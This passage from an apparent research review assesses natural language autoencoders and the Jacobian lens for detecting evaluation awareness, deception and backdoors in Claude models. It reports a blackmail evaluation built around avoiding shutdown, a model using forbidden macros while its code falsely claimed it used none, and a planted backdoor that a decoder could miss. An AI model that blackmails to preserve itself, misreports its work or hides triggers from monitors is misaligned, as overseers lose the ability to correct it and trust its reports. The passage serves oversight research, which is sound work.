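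Flagging a transcript on any one of 50 descriptions magnifies small error rates. If the other 3% were all false alarms and that rate were the same everywhere, the procedure would wrongly flag 78% of transcripts. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations, so the false alarm rate on ordinary text must be much lower than 3%.

The first comparison was between 16 evaluations and real use. The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports shares of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used real coding sessions as a noise floor, and the procedure flagged 2 of 50 (4%). Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the underlying rate could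 plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a share just above 5% is hard to distinguish from noise.

The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted this vector at every layer. The readings rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations in this experiment. Because the researchers also added the vector at the layer the NLA reads, the increase shows that the NLA can decode a vector about testing, but not that it correctly decodes a suspicion that arises naturally. The decrease is somewhat more informative, since it suggests that the unsteered activations already contained something similar.

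For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The readings were equal or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

The blackmail evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, comes closest to a check with a known answer. It was the only evaluation where the model said it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these statements. Sampling explains part of the difference. If the statement takes up 2% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss it 36% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention suspicion. A low reading is therefore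 poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, because a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Choosing better positions to describe might still help. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranker to pick positions using the structure of a chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate from describing every position. However, they trained the ranker on labelled descriptions of the same kind of threat, which an auditor with a new problem won't have at first.

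### Suspicion of a test or recognition of a format

Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness support Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA may only be detecting how artificial a prompt looks. Two published examples mention a "GPQA-style question" and "MMLU-style question conventions", naming well-known benchmarks. A model could recognize an exam format without suspecting that it is being tested, as a tutor does when helping a student with homework.

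The objection is strongest against the realism edits, which mainly change how a prompt looks. It is weaker against the steering experiment, because the steering vector came from a statement about testing rather than from formatting.

A tester could separate the two explanations by varying a prompt's appearance independently of the evidence that it is a test. They could take a benchmark-style prompt and a casual one, and begin each with either "The last batch was a test and this one is live" or "The last batch was live and this one is a test". The two sentences use the same words, so a decoder that only picks up nearby words should respond to both in the same way.

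| Prompt and opening sentence | Reading if the NLA detects suspicion | Reading if it detects an artificial look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark style, "live" | Low | High |
| Benchmark style, "test" | High | High |
| Casual style, "live" | Low | Low |
| Casual style, "test" | High | Low |

The model might not believe the opening sentence, so the tester should ask it in separate runs whether the conversation is a test. This check relies on the model answering honestly.

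Gurnee and colleagues showed that this kind of content affects behaviour, whatever we call it. In a similar blackmail scenario, they removed the Jacobian-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "testing" from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Their list mixes words about artificiality with words about testing. Removing each group separately, with an unrelated group as a control, would show which one was preventing blackmail.

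### Findings with independent support

Evidence independent of the NLA supports some of its findings. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, they likewise found that references to the language of the eventual reply appeared well in advance, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

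The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. So the researchers suspected that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and they found such examples in the training data.

That is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't confirm every part of the descriptions. A model could learn from such examples to answer in Russian without representing anything about the user's first language. All five transcripts also ended in a language switch, so it would help to know how often the NLA mentions Russian in similar conversations that stay in English.

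In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, the feature-tracing method from the Dallas example. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

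The graphs support the claim about the calculation, but not the NLA's references to deception. These references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. In what seems to be the same scenario or a very similar one, the Jacobian lens showed "secret" immediately after the tool's wrong result. But the system prompt had described tool outputs as hidden from the user, so the word may just reflect that.

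Claims about intentions are even harder to check when no such graph is available. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and its code included a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The code shows that the statement was false, but not why the model included it.

For such cases, Šekrst and Geld propose requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. An untested description may be enough to decide where to look next, but not to support a finding in an audit.

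### Information a decoder can't put into words

A decoder may also miss something because the model cannot express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) provides a possible example in Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. In the middle layers, the signal from the phrase is at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. Someone searching those layers for signs of French would therefore miss it, although the final layer processes it like ordinary French.

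Gurnee and colleagues show that a harmless quantity can go unreported in the same way. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track how many characters fit on a line. It breaks the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the Jacobian lens. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties doesn't change where the lines break. When the model is asked how long the lines are, numbers do appear, and in one example the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. Asking a model about its reasoning can therefore make information readable that wasn't readable during the original task.

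The lens directions active at any one point account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might rely entirely on the rest. An NLA isn't limited to the same directions and reconstructs much more of the variance, so it could describe some of what the lens misses. But its training barely rewards describing a small signal. If a trigger accounted for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the FVE by only about 0.001.

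A tester can look for this kind of blind spot by planting a trigger, using patching to find a layer where it affects the output, and running the decoder on that layer's activations. If a probe detects the trigger there but the decoder never mentions it, the decoder has missed information that the model uses. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't train such a probe without already knowing the trigger, so decoder descriptions that never mention a backdoor are weak evidence that there isn't one.
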